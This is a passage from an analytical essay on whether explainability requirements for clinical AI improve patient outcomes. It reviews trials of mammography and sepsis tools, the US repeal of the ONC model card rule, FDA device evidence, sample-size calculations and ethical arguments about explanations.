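If the AI had found the extra cancers but left interval cancers at 1.76, the share of cancers found at screening would still have risen to 78.4%. So about two-thirds of the improvement comes from finding more cancers, and the rest from the uncertain fall in interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused the women problems. In the position paper's view, most were worth finding because they were small, invasive and hadn't spread to the lymph nodes. Later screening rounds should show whether finding them early prevents advanced disease.

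The gain came without more false alarms. In both groups, 98.5% of healthy women got a correct all-clear, according to a summary by France's cancer agency, the Institut national du cancer. Radiologists also did 44% fewer readings.

The marks probably contributed to the improvement, since explanations helped radiologists looking for lung lesions. But the AI also decided which mammograms got a second reader, and its score alone might have made radiologists search harder. No group had the scores without the marks, so MASAI can't isolate the effect of the marks. It does show that the whole arrangement works in Swedish screening, with an opaque network whose only explanations were the marks.

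### Language models in live clinics

A large language model usually gives reasons with its advice, so it is harder to separate the effects of the two. In 2025, Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, published results from AI Consult, a tool it worked on with OpenAI. The tool checked the record as a clinician filled it in and displayed a green, yellow or red signal with written comments on possible mistakes. The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent doctors rated a sample of the records and judged that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

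Patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly between the two groups. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway, so a real benefit would be hard to detect this way. The tool also prompted clinicians to complete their notes, and fuller notes could have raised the ratings even if the care was the same.

Clinicians without the tool got neither the signal nor the comments, so the study can't show how much the comments added. A trial could test this by showing some clinicians only the colour. But with this kind of tool, most of the advice may be in the explanation, and a red light alone might be useless to someone who can't tell whether it refers to the diagnosis or the dose.

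Some developers have used language models for purposes other than explaining things to clinicians. The San Diego team added one to COMPOSER for patients whose scores were hard to interpret. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes how the language model considers 19 conditions, including several that mimic sepsis, to make the prediction more certain. The only language-model trial in Taj and colleagues' review tested 50 doctors on standardised cases and found no improvement in their diagnostic reasoning.

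### Did the explained tools do better?

The table compares the five deployments that measured effects on patients and had some control for what would have happened otherwise.

| Tool | What users saw | Who received it | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's model, randomised trial | A warning | Emergency staff and a pharmacist | Random assignment | 1.6 more days alive and out of hospital |
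| Hourly risk score at 19 hospitals | A score | Remote nurses | Hospitals not yet using it | 16% lower mortality |
| TREWS | Measurements, the main ones starred | Treating clinicians | Prompt against late response | 18.7% lower mortality |
| COMPOSER | The model's top reasons | Emergency nurses | Forecast from earlier months | 17% lower mortality |
| MASAI | A score, with marks on some images | Radiologists | Random assignment | 12% fewer interval cancers, not significant |

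The studies reported mortality reductions of 16%, 17% and 18.7%, with only slightly larger reductions for the tools known to have displayed reasons. These differences aren't meaningful by themselves, because the studies covered different patients and used different comparisons, and the 18.7% figure doesn't come from a comparison with care without the tool. Still, a large benefit from explanations ought to be easier to see.

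Epic's model is more informative because hospitals used it in different ways. Clinicians could look up its inputs, yet staff at one health system ignored most of its alerts, while patients benefited at a hospital that sent the warning to a pharmacist. TREWS also listed its inputs, and clinicians answered nearly all its alerts, so showing the inputs doesn't explain the difference. Validation, staffing and alert design seem more likely causes, though *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* points out that the two systems also differed in training data, definition of sepsis and hospital support.

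A direct test would give every clinician the same AI and randomly hide its explanations from some of them. Taj and colleagues' review would have excluded such a trial, because it left out studies that compared algorithms with each other rather than with ordinary care. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) comes fairly close. It studied a tool already in use at Chinese hospitals that shows a patient's risk over time, the factors behind it and a written recommendation. Sixteen kidney specialists and obstetricians worked on cases with and without the tool. They were significantly more confident with it and about as accurate, but the study did not test the explanations separately from the rest of the tool or measure patient outcomes.

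Deaths would be a hard outcome to use. A standard approximation for the number of patients needed in each group is

n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the death rate and d is the difference the trial should detect. If reasons accounted for about a quarter of COMPOSER's estimated effect, or 0.5 points on a death rate of 10%, the trial would need about 58,000 septic patients in each group. The San Diego departments see about 2,700 a year, so they would take some 40 years to finish.

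Studying what nurses do could give useful results much sooner. COMPOSER sends about 2,800 alerts a year, and if a fifth are right, about 2,250 are false alarms. Hiding the reasons on half the alerts for a year would show whether nurses who see reasons pass fewer false alarms to doctors, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. The same records would show whether those nurses also dismiss more patients who really have sepsis, though with only about 560 true alerts the margin would be closer to eight points.

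## Has any explanation rule changed error or harm rates?

Nobody has shown that an explanation rule changed how often clinical AI causes errors or harms patients. Europe's main duties haven't begun, the UK's are still recommendations, and in the US, software makers have to meet the reviewability condition only if they want their product exempt from device law. The closest thing to a test is a US rule that made vendors of health record software supply model cards with their predictive tools. Vendors had to comply from January 2025, but the government has repealed the requirement with effect from 28 December 2026, and nobody seems to have measured whether it helped patients.

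### The model card rule

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs the federal certification scheme for health record software. Participation is voluntary for vendors, but the California Department of Justice (2026) cites an ONC report that nearly all non-federal acute care hospitals use certified software. In January 2024, ONC published the HTI-1 rule, which required vendors to give users 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supplied, such as a sepsis alert.

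According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on the repeal, HTI-1 required vendors to document who built and paid for a tool, its intended patients, known risks, training data and performance, and how they would maintain it. Vendors also had to manage their tools' risks. All this is documentation, so even a perfect study of HTI-1 would provide little evidence about interpretable models or post hoc explanations.

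In December 2025, ONC proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would remove the cards, and it released the final version on 26 October 2026. GAO's notice, *Department of Health and Human Services*, gives an effective date of 28 December 2026, with a few parts following on 1 January 2027. The change to predictive tools takes effect on 28 December. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* tied it to the rule's main effective date, and Nonalgorithmic gives 28 December for the final version too.

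### Why ONC removed the cards

In the proposal, ONC says vendors reported that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the cards while treating patients. ONC had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed one attribute. It also had no public evidence that the cards had led a hospital to drop a poor algorithm or test one on its own patients. ONC concluded that it had wrongly assumed hospitals would find the information valuable when deciding whether to use a tool.

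When ONC introduced HTI-1, it also estimated that better information would lead hospitals to choose more sensitive sepsis models, saving up to $3 billion over ten years. It now said it understood that these benefits weren't appearing. Vendors complained that the rule burdened them but not other technology companies with similar products, and ONC accepted that it lacked the power to treat them all alike. Finally, a January 2025 executive order had told agencies to review what they had done under the previous administration's AI policy, and ONC said that removing the cards would comply with the order.

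ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), generally aims to reduce the burden on developers and support innovation. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, ONC dropped the cards because they were of little use during care, compliance costs discouraged investment, and it viewed the safety of algorithms as a matter for FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule.

The claim about clinicians' time comes from a 2025 letter by the EHR Association, which had an obvious interest in the matter because its members, developers of record software, had to produce the cards. The association later welcomed the final rule (EHR Association, 2026). The claim is still plausible, since a nurse responding to an alert has little use for a description of the training data.

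The cost argument is harder to assess. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports the total saving that ONC expects from the rule. But the rule removes 14 of the certification scheme's 60 criteria and revises another seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*), so the cards account for only part of that sum. Vendors had also paid to create the cards before the rule was finalized.

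### Who reads a model card?

Most of the public comments opposed removing the cards, according to Nonalgorithmic, and some argued that ONC had considered the wrong readers. The American Medical Informatics Association, or AMIA (2026), whose members work on health data and software, says this kind of transparency mainly helps health systems evaluate tools, rather than helping individual clinicians make decisions at the bedside. Hospitals ask current and prospective vendors for model cards when considering a purchase. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* identifies the intended readers as procurement officers, compliance staff and quality committees, who needed the same information from every vendor to compare products.

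If this is right, counting how often clinicians open the cards is a poor test. Suppose none of a hospital's 3,000 nurses and doctors ever opens a card, but one analyst reads the sepsis card before the hospital buys the tool and notices that the vendor never tested the tool on cancer patients. Use would look close to zero, but the card could still affect the care of every patient the tool scores. Usage logs might not even include the analyst if the vendor had emailed the card.

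Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, adds evidence from an inquiry that began in 2022. Many hospitals told his office that they relied on vendors' assurances that their tools were ethical and unbiased. Hospitals generally couldn't see how the models worked, because vendors treated the details as proprietary. Some had removed race from the data but hadn't checked whether this made the results fairer. Bonta also objects to relying on the nondiscrimination rule alone, because it requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race, sex or age, and the cards helped them do that.

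The inquiry began before the cards existed, so it shows that hospitals lacked information but can't show whether the cards supplied it in a form they could use. The other evidence in the two comments is mostly about what people want. Bonta cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and hospital group, in which about 90% of some 150 respondents rated transparency as important. AMIA cites a survey in which 78% of physicians said that clear explanations of AI decisions would be useful. Like trust questionnaires, these surveys don't measure what people do with the information.

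One of Bonta's examples shows how a card might prevent harm. Hospitals and insurers used an algorithm to choose patients for extra care, and in 2019 researchers reported in *Science* that it was far less likely to select Black patients. It predicted the cost of care as a stand-in for medical need, and Black patients, who have less access to care, tend to cost less when equally ill. The researchers found the fault by analysing the algorithm's results. If a card had stated plainly that the algorithm predicted cost, a committee could have asked whether cost was the right target, but it might have thought cost a sensible measure, as the developers did.

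### Did anyone measure the effect?

Nobody seems to have published a count of how often anyone opened a card or how many purchases a card changed, including ONC and its critics. Vendors can collect this kind of data. Elsewhere in the same proposal, ONC uses their figures to show that clinicians use a different function, which compares a patient's medication lists from different sources. Epic's customers used it to reconcile 66 million medications in 2024. The cards weren't in use until 2025, so those figures couldn't cover them.

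ONC also decided quickly. Some of the searches of its product database that it cites date from June and August 2025, six to eight months after the cards became available. AMIA asked what literature review or monitoring supported ONC's statement that there was no evidence. AMIA also concedes that there isn't enough evidence to judge how well the cards work, and argues for waiting for more.

ONC's forecast depended on hospitals moving to better sepsis models, but more than 100 organisations were still using the weaker first version of Epic's model in August 2025. This suggests the cards hadn't caused a rush to upgrade. However, eight months is a short time to replace hospital software, and without the cards, more hospitals might have kept the old version.

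ONC doesn't report how often predictive tools contributed to harm before or after January 2025. Without the earlier figure, even a careful measurement in 2026 couldn't show a change. The savings ONC expected to build up over ten years would also be hard to see after one year.

### What "no evidence of effect" means here

A large trial that finds almost no difference is evidence that a rule doesn't work, but a small trial that finds no significant difference leaves the question open. No one ran a trial of the model cards, which is the main reason ONC could truthfully say it had seen no evidence of benefit.

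The lack of published evidence should still change one's opinion a little, in proportion to how likely such evidence would have been if the cards worked. Suppose someone thought in January 2025 that the cards had a 50% chance of helping patients. If they did help, the chance that anyone would publish proof within a year was perhaps 5%, since no one was required to collect the data. After a year with no proof, the probability that they help is

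0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 49%

If ONC had collected usage records from the main vendors and found that almost no hospital committee had read a card, the probability would have fallen much further. Likewise, supporters of the rule can't treat the lack of reported harm from the cards as a sign that the cards worked.

ONC could reasonably have repealed a costly rule without proof that it was useless, since vendors bear the cost whether or not the rule has any benefit. But ONC also claimed that the expected benefits "are not being realized," and its evidence doesn't show whether they were.

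### Three devices out of 1,357

Few studies measure what AI tools do to patients, so it is hard to tell whether a rule reduces harm from the tools. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for trials of every AI device FDA had authorised up to 5 December 2025. They followed the links to registered trials in FDA's public summaries and ran automated searches for published studies.

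| Stage | Devices | Share of all devices |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised by FDA | 1,357 | 100% |
| Linked to a registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted on the trial register | 12 | 0.9% |
| Published in a peer-reviewed journal | 12 | 0.9% |
| Evaluated on patient-centred outcomes | 3 | 0.2% |

In 28 of the 34 trials, the main outcome was diagnostic accuracy or another indirect measure, rather than a patient-centred outcome such as death, serious illness, quality of life or the ability to function. Nine trials had fewer than 100 participants, and only nine had more than 500. Radiology had 1,059 devices and three registered trials.

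The 0.2% figure is probably too low. The researchers found registered trials through the summaries that manufacturers file with FDA, so they could have missed trials that began after authorisation or that hospitals ran without the manufacturer. But even if they missed nine such trials for every one they found, only about 2% of devices would have been tested on patient-centred outcomes. The lack of a trial doesn't suggest that a device is harmful. FDA has monitoring data that it doesn't publish, and many of these devices perform limited tasks, such as measuring something on a scan, for which a mortality trial would make little sense.

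The review covers devices, while the model cards cover tools inside health record software, many of which FDA doesn't regulate. Those unregulated tools are probably studied even less, because their vendors don't have to show FDA anything before selling them.

### Adverse event reports and recalls

Without trials, we can look for harm in the reports that FDA collects when devices go wrong. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 691 AI devices to these reports and to FDA's list of recalls. They found 489 adverse event reports, involving only 36 of the devices. Of these reports, 458 described malfunctions, 30 described injuries and one described a death. Manufacturers had recalled 40 of the devices, about 6%, a total of 113 times. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite a similar figure from a study of 950 devices,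 in which 6% had a recall, nearly half of them within a year of clearance.

The one death reported among 691 devices can't be turned into a rate of harm, because nobody knows how many patients the devices were used on. The reports also seem to leave out the kind of harm that matters here. If an AI overlooks a tumour and the radiologist agrees with it, the patient, the hospital and perhaps the radiologist will see a missed cancer rather than a device failure, and may never file a report.

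The problems that do get reported are often unrelated to AI advice. The recalls that Lin and colleagues list include ones for low battery life, a probe handle that might crack, and a scanner loud enough to damage hearing. Most of the recalls (85 of 113) involved software, but some of those were for programs that started slowly or brought up the wrong patient's scan. A few concerned wrong results, including one device whose low sensitivity delayed diagnosis. None of the examples describes a clinician making a mistake by following plausible advice, which is the kind of mistake explanations are meant to prevent.

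The study also contains what looks like a test of a transparency measure. In 2021, the FDA recommended more transparency and better monitoring of safety and bias, so Lin and colleagues compared devices cleared before and after that. Of the newer devices, 2.0% had an adverse event report, compared with 7.1% of the older ones, a statistically significant difference.

However, the researchers counted reports in November 2024, when the newer devices had been on sale for less than four years and some of the older ones for decades, so the older devices had had more chances to fail. The newer devices were also less likely to have published the results of a safety assessment (13.4% compared with 36.8%), although they were more likely to have put test data online. Crediting the 2021 recommendations with the fall in reports would require explaining why publishing fewer safety results didn't make devices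 more dangerous.

An explanation rule that reduces harm could even increase the number of reports. In an invented example, AI errors harm 1,000 patients a year and staff report 1% of the cases, or 10. A new rule reduces the harm to 800 patients, but because staff now understand the tools better, they recognise and report 2% of the cases, or 16. Harm has fallen by 20% while reports have risen by 60%. Similarly, a hospital with no reports may be safe or may not be looking for errors.

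### How many patients would a test need?

The formula used earlier for sepsis deaths, n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d², gives a trial about an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Suppose that 1.0% of patients come to harm without model cards and 0.9% with them. Using the average of the two rates for p, each group needs

n ≈ 16 × 0.0095 × 0.9905 / 0.001² ≈ 150,000 patients

That makes 300,000 in all, nearly three times as many as in MASAI, the Swedish screening trial.

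The real number would be larger, because a rule applies to whole hospitals. Patients at one hospital share its staff, its habits and its neighbourhood, so 5,000 of them provide less information than 5,000 patients from all over the country. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying n by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of patients per hospital and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between hospitals. Even a ρ of 0.001 matters a lot. In this example, it means that hospitals' harm rates typically differ from the average by about 0.3 percentage points, which is three times the effect the trial is looking for. With 5,000 patients per hospital, the multiplier is 6, and each group needs about 900,000 patients at 180 hospitals. Adding more patients at the same hospitals wouldn't help much, since the trial would need about 150 hospitals in each group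 however many patients each one had.

A fall from 1.0% to 0.9% is also optimistic, because it would mean that paperwork about predictive tools had prevented a tenth of all harm in the hospital, including falls, infections and surgical mistakes. If a tenth of the harm involved wrong advice from a predictive tool, and the cards led hospitals to prevent a fifth of that, the overall rate would fall only from 1.00% to 0.98%. That difference is a fifth as large, so the trial would need 25 times as many patients.

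A change in what hospitals do would be much easier to detect. ONC said that the cards might lead hospitals to remove a deficient algorithm or test one on local data. If 10% of hospitals did either in a year without the cards and 20% did so with them, about 200 hospitals in each group would be enough to detect the difference.

| What changes | Without cards | With cards | Needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
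| All harm to patients, large effect | 1.0% | 0.9% | 150,000 patients, before allowing for clustering |
| All harm to patients, smaller effect | 1.00% | 0.98% | 3.9 million patients, before allowing for clustering |
| Hospitals that remove a tool or test it locally | 10% | 20% | 200 hospitals |

### A staggered start

ONC could have tested the rule by introducing it at different times in different places. For example, it could have randomly assigned half of 1,600 hospitals to get the cards in January 2025 and the other half in January 2026. Hospitals in the same chain often share software and committees, so they would be assigned together. Every hospital would eventually get the cards, and a bad flu season or a new sepsis guideline would affect both halves equally. Because the assignment is random, careful hospitals would be equally likely to be in either half. With more than two start dates,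 researchers could also see whether the effect grows as committees get used to the cards.

During 2025, vendors would record who opened the cards, and hospitals would record which tools they bought, switched off, adjusted or tested. Hospitals could also calculate how many sepsis cases their alerts missed and how many alerts were false, as University of Michigan researchers did from existing records. Nonalgorithmic describes a Medicare pilot in which AI helped decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and 84% were approved after human review, so reviewers approved more than half of the requests the AI had not. Those were payment decisions, but a hospital could count overturned alerts in the same way.

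With 800 hospitals in each half and 5,000 patients at each, and assuming the same ρ, the comparison could detect a fall in harm from 1.00% to about 0.95%, enough to catch the large effect in the table but not the smaller one. It would also show at which step the process had stopped. If hardly any committees had read the cards, and hospitals with cards had changed no more of their tools than hospitals without them, ONC would have had good evidence for repeal. If twice as many hospitals with cards as without had dropped or retested a tool, ONC would have had a reason to keep the rule while researchers looked for an effect on patients.

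Some hospitals in the waiting half would probably have asked their vendors for the cards anyway, which would have made the effect look smaller than it was. The design would also have delayed any benefit to the waiting half by a year. But it would have cost little extra, because vendors had to prepare the cards for the first half in any case.

ONC could have staggered the repeal in the same way, but the requirement ends everywhere on the same day. Some hospitals will keep the cards by writing them into their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. Comparing these hospitals with the rest won't reveal much about the cards' effect, because hospitals that insist on model cards are probably more careful about AI in other ways too. But vendors may have records of who opened the cards in 2025 and 2026, and publishing those records would at least show whether ONC was right that nobody was reading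 the cards.

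## Should explanations be required if they do not improve bedside decisions?

Requiring explanations could be worthwhile even if clinicians catch no more errors, because people also want them for auditing models, finding out who was responsible for a mistake, and respecting patients' rights. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 publications on whether clinical AI has to be explainable and found neither a consensus nor a trend towards one. It describes two camps. One follows the philosopher Alex John London, who argued in 2019 that accuracy matters more than explanation. The other follows Luciano Floridi, who would add explicability to the four usual principles of medical ethics (respecting patients' autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice).

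### The comparison with drugs

London starts from the fact that doctors often don't know why their treatments work. They prescribe lithium to stabilise mood and paracetamol for pain, although nobody fully understands how either drug works. Careful testing justifies these prescriptions, and London holds that test results are often more reliable than the theories meant to explain them. For example, surgeons performed radical mastectomies for decades on the theory that removing more tissue would stop the cancer from returning, until trials showed that less drastic operations worked as well. On this view, if doctors may use an unexplained drug that works, they may also use an unexplained AI that works. *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023) calls this a consistency argument.

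Critics reply that a doctor who prescribes lithium at least knows what went into the decision. Blackman and Veerapen quote an example in which the doctor would hold back if hardly anyone of the patient's age or ethnicity had taken part in the trials. They answer that a doctor can do the same with a black box by comparing the patient with the people in its training data. That seems right, but the doctor would need documentation of the data, so it is a better argument for model cards than for heat maps.

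A drug also tends to work much the same way in different hospitals, while an AI model may not. One model for detecting diabetic eye disease did better than specialists in development, but poor lighting at a hospital in Thailand made many photographs impossible to grade. Blackman and Veerapen say that open development practices would reveal such weaknesses. But a clinic would learn that its own lamps were too dim from a few days of trial use, not from a description of the training data.

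The comparison with drugs is weakest on testing. Regulators normally expect randomised trials before they approve a new drug, and about half of the drugs that reach the final stage of trials fail there, despite plausible theories and promising early results. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, point out that the FDA cleared most AI devices as substantially equivalent to devices already on the market, usually without a clinical trial. Almost none of these devices has a known patient-centred trial, so most clinical AI is closer to a drug that has done well in the laboratory than to lithium.

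Babic and colleagues make the drug comparison themselves, since many doctors trust an approved drug without knowing the details of its trials. But they conclude that regulators should ask for more well-designed trials, at least for higher-risk devices, and put less weight on explanations. The comparison is a good reason not to insist on explanations for an AI that has passed such a trial, but it doesn't apply to AIs that haven't.

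Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2022), in *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare*, reject the comparison for another reason. Medicine doesn't treat every tool like a drug. Only specialists may operate X-ray machines, for example, because the machines can fail in ways that their users need to control. Cinà and colleagues also warn against starting many trials of tools that nobody understands, because trials are slow and expensive, their participants often differ from ordinary patients, and their results go out of date. Developers can use explanations to weed out implausible models before trials. Cinà and colleagues say that most models are eliminated at this stage, but give no figures. This argument supports developers using explanations, which Babic and colleagues accept, but it doesn't support showing them to nurses.

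### Accuracy and what it leaves out

London also warns that choosing a less accurate model harms patients through missed diagnoses and needless tests. Blackman and Veerapen add that explainable models are a subset of all possible models, so the best explainable model can at most equal the best model overall. This is true but doesn't settle much, because developers have only the best model found so far, and Rudin's point was that for tabular data the accuracy gap is often negligible. A model's accuracy also affects patients only through what the clinician does after seeing its output.

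Suppose a black box is right 90% of the time and a readable model 87%. With either one, clinicians end up right in 95% of the cases the AI gets right. With the black box, they also end up right in 40% of the cases it gets wrong. The team's accuracy with the black box is

0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 89.5%

and the readable model matches it only if

0.87 × 0.95 + 0.13 × s = 89.5%, which gives s ≈ 53%

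Clinicians would have to recover from 53% of the wrong advice instead of 40% to offset a three-point loss of accuracy. None of the clinician experiments described earlier found a reliable gain of that size from explanations, so London's warning applies wherever the accuracy gap is real.

The usual counterexample is the pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective. London replies, in a passage that Blackman and Veerapen quote, that calling this a bias assumes the model was meant to predict risk independently of current care. London is right that the prediction was accurate for patients who got that care, and that the error lay in using it to decide who could safely go home. But the researchers noticed the problem only because they could read the rules of a companion model. The asthma rule would have improved the model's score in a test on past records, and a trial might have exposed the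 problem only after some asthma patients had gone home.

### False reassurance about single patients

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) caution against requiring explainability. As Cinà and colleagues summarise their argument, explanations can help people study a model's general behaviour, but not judge one patient's result, because users often can't tell whether the explanation is sensible and fall back on intuition. Babic and colleagues call what users gain "ersatz understanding", because a post hoc explanation can convince doctors that they understand a black box when they don't. Changing a few pixels can also change the explanation completely. Afroogh and colleagues add that these explanations tend to be least accurate in borderline cases, where doctors would most want help.

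Cinà and colleagues accept much of this for images but not for health records. A bright patch over a kidney doesn't show whether the model has recognised a kidney. If the software highlights a patient's body mass index and blood sugar, however, the doctor knows what those are and can consider whether they make sense as reasons. This distinction is fair, although a doctor who knows what an input means may still not know what the model did with it, as the two sepsis models with identical SHAP shares showed.

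In *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) argue more broadly that an approximate explanation can still be useful, as simplified models are in science. They compare such explanations to doctors' accounts of their own judgments, which other people rely on even though they don't reproduce what happened in the doctors' brains. In one experiment they cite, explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change when its inputs changed. *AI in Cardiac Imaging* notes that, unlike a model, a person can be questioned about a decision. You can now question a language model too, but its answers may be no more faithful than its first explanation.

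Hatherley and colleagues' main clinical evidence is the lung-lesion experiment described earlier. They quote its conclusion that people with explanations were more likely to overrule the AI when it was wrong. Haas and colleagues report that participants with explanations in the same experiment overruled wrong outputs less often. Both accounts might be right about different participants or different kinds of error. But the safety argument depends on this point, and it would be unwise to base a rule on an experiment that two groups of researchers interpret in opposite ways.

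### Four purposes

Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, conclude that leaving explainability out of clinical decision support threatens core medical values. Only part of their case depends on clinicians catching errors. They also cite liability, fairness, informed consent and developers' need to check their models. These purposes call for different kinds of transparency.

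| Purpose | Who needs it | What serves it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catching errors at the bedside | The treating clinician | Outputs the clinician can check, such as a marked spot on a scan or a quoted source | Many experiments, mostly disappointing for heat maps and lists of factors |
| Audit | Developers, regulators, hospital committees | Readable models, explanations studied over many cases, results for each group of patients | Several serious faults found, but little to show how many audits miss |
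| Accountability | Investigators, courts, harmed patients | Records of the model's version, inputs and output, and of who did what | Mostly proposals |
| Patient rights | Patients and their families | Notice that AI was involved, its risks, the reasons for a decision and a way to challenge it | Legal and ethical argument more than measurement |

Amann and colleagues give an example of an audit from Mount Sinai hospital in New York, where a model seemed good at identifying high-risk patients from their X-rays but had learned to recognise the machine used for patients in intensive care. They argue that explanation methods let developers find such faults before clinical testing, which saves time and money. But they also report that the model performed far worse at other hospitals, so a test on outside data would have been enough to show that something was wrong, as with the COVID-19 models.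 *Data-intensive medicine and healthcare*, an editorial, reports a similar view from Pierce and colleagues, who think accuracy is enough for treating today's patient and that the best reason to want explanations is to improve future care. Neither auditing a model nor improving future care requires showing explanations at the bedside.

Accountability depends even less on the explanations the clinician saw. After a missed case of sepsis, an investigator has to find out whether the model failed to raise an alert, the alert reached nobody, or a nurse dismissed it. Babic and colleagues think readable models help because investigators can retrace the calculation, while post hoc explanations only approximate the calculation and so can obscure the cause of a mistake. A system may also combine several black boxes, each with its own partial explanation. A log would be more useful than these explanations,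 and if the hospital had kept the exact version of the model, the investigator could rerun the case and change one input at a time, which nurses don't have time to do during a shift.

But even a complete account of the calculation wouldn't show who should have prevented the error. *Ethical-legal implications of AI-powered healthcare in critical perspective* treats "how does it work?" and "who is responsible?" as separate parts of explicability. Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, uses the term "accountability vacuum" for the failure to settle who is responsible for buying, testing, monitoring and correcting clinical AI. Agyei proposes incident investigations and ways for patients to seek redress.

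Amann and colleagues also fear that doctors who can't question a black box will follow it to avoid blame. Explanations might make this worse, because a doctor who overrides well-argued advice and turns out to be wrong could find the decision harder to defend.

### What patients are owed

Amann and colleagues argue that patients can't give proper consent if their doctor can't explain how an AI reached its recommendation. Blackman and Veerapen answer that doctors already get valid consent without such explanations, since patients agree to treatment for illnesses with no known cause and for conditions that doctors diagnose by ruling out everything else. Blackman and Veerapen see an AI's unexplained contribution to a diagnosis as no greater obstacle to consent.

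The two sides are closer than they look. Amann and colleagues accept that patients needn't know every detail of an AI system, just as they needn't know every detail of an MRI scan before having one. At a minimum, they want doctors to be able to describe what the system takes in, what it produces and how it learned from examples. A good leaflet could cover all of that. They also worry that an AI might aim for the longest survival when the patient cares more about avoiding suffering. Patients do need to know the model's goal, but a developer can state it in one sentence. *To explain or not to explain*, a later paper with Amann as its first author, is more cautious and accepts that explanations can mislead and aren't always necessary.

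The argument for readable models is much stronger when an AI helps to ration care. Babic and colleagues, who oppose a general requirement, imagine a system that uses predictions of kidney damage to decide who gets one of a limited number of dialysis machines. They would use a readable model there even if it were somewhat less accurate, because people are entitled to know how a hospital allocates such a scarce resource. A patient turned down by a points system could show that the hospital had entered a test result wrongly, or argue that a rule was unfair. With a black box, the patient could challenge the data but not the rule. This reason for transparency would hold even if readable models prevented no errors.

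Blackman and Veerapen think a black box could still be acceptable here if a person makes the final decision, since the patient could appeal against that person's reasons. That works only if the person has reasons beyond the score, and a committee that accepts the score every time has no others to give the patient. Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, go further and argue that current concepts of explainability can't accommodate patients' interests at all.

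### Verification as an alternative

Afroogh and colleagues propose verifying black boxes instead of trying to explain them to users. Qualified experts would test an AI's outputs against established knowledge and real results, and certify the systems that passed. Clinicians would then rely on a certified system much as they rely on paracetamol, while researchers continued to study how the system works. Their proposal is a research programme and has not been tested.

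Some verification can happen one answer at a time. *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* (Stan, Stiglic and Juarez, 2026) introduces 15 new papers, several of which take this approach. One proposes a system, not yet built, that looks up sources for its recommendations and keeps a tamper-evident record of where each piece of evidence came from. Another describes a nutrition advice system in which a structured database of diseases, nutrients and foods determines the recommendations, and a language model only puts them into words. This leaves the model much less room to invent reasons, though the system still needs clinical validation.

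Researchers can also test a model's consistency without looking inside it. In a third paper, language models received the same thyroid ultrasound findings once in words and once as numbers, and often gave inconsistent results. Babic and colleagues propose letting clinicians run a similar test by changing an input and asking for the output again. That would show a nurse directly how much a sepsis score depended on the pulse, which the SHAP shares couldn't.

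A clinician can check only some kinds of output. They can compare a quoted guideline with the original, but they can't confirm a prediction that a patient will develop sepsis within four hours until the four hours have passed. A doctor who looks up every source may also save little time by using the AI.

Local validation avoids this problem by testing the model on a hospital's own records or in a silent trial, before its output affects anyone. It would have caught the problem with dim lamps in Thailand. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging*, a systematic review, found that developers rarely tested their models on outside data. It also recommends checking the explanations at each new site, because a model could stay accurate while relying on different features. Explanations could therefore be part of verification if the people reading them had the time and data to test them.

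A large university hospital can do this work more easily than a small one, which may have neither a data team nor enough cases. A clinic with 100 sepsis cases a year could estimate the share that its alerts catch to within only about eight percentage points. Regulators could ask vendors to pay, but vendors would pass on some of the cost and have an interest in the result.

Monitoring can detect later changes, and Hatherley and colleagues, who defend explanations, also want detailed surveillance of AI after it goes on sale. But detection can be slow. Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 women a year, about 80 of whom have breast cancer, and normally finds 64 of those cancers with an AI's help. After a software update, the share it finds falls from 80% to 70%, so it misses 24 cancers a year instead of 16. The number missed can vary by about seven in either direction by chance alone, so eight extra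 misses would barely stand out. The clinic also wouldn't have the full count until the women's next screening, perhaps two years later. Pooling figures from ten clinics would make the fall obvious, but only if it happened at most of them.

Treatment can also distort the figures. If a sepsis alert is right and a nurse acts on it quickly, the patient may recover without ever meeting the definition of sepsis, and the monitoring team will record a false alarm. Overlooked tumours make a model look more accurate than it is, because they count as correct all-clears until the patient develops symptoms.

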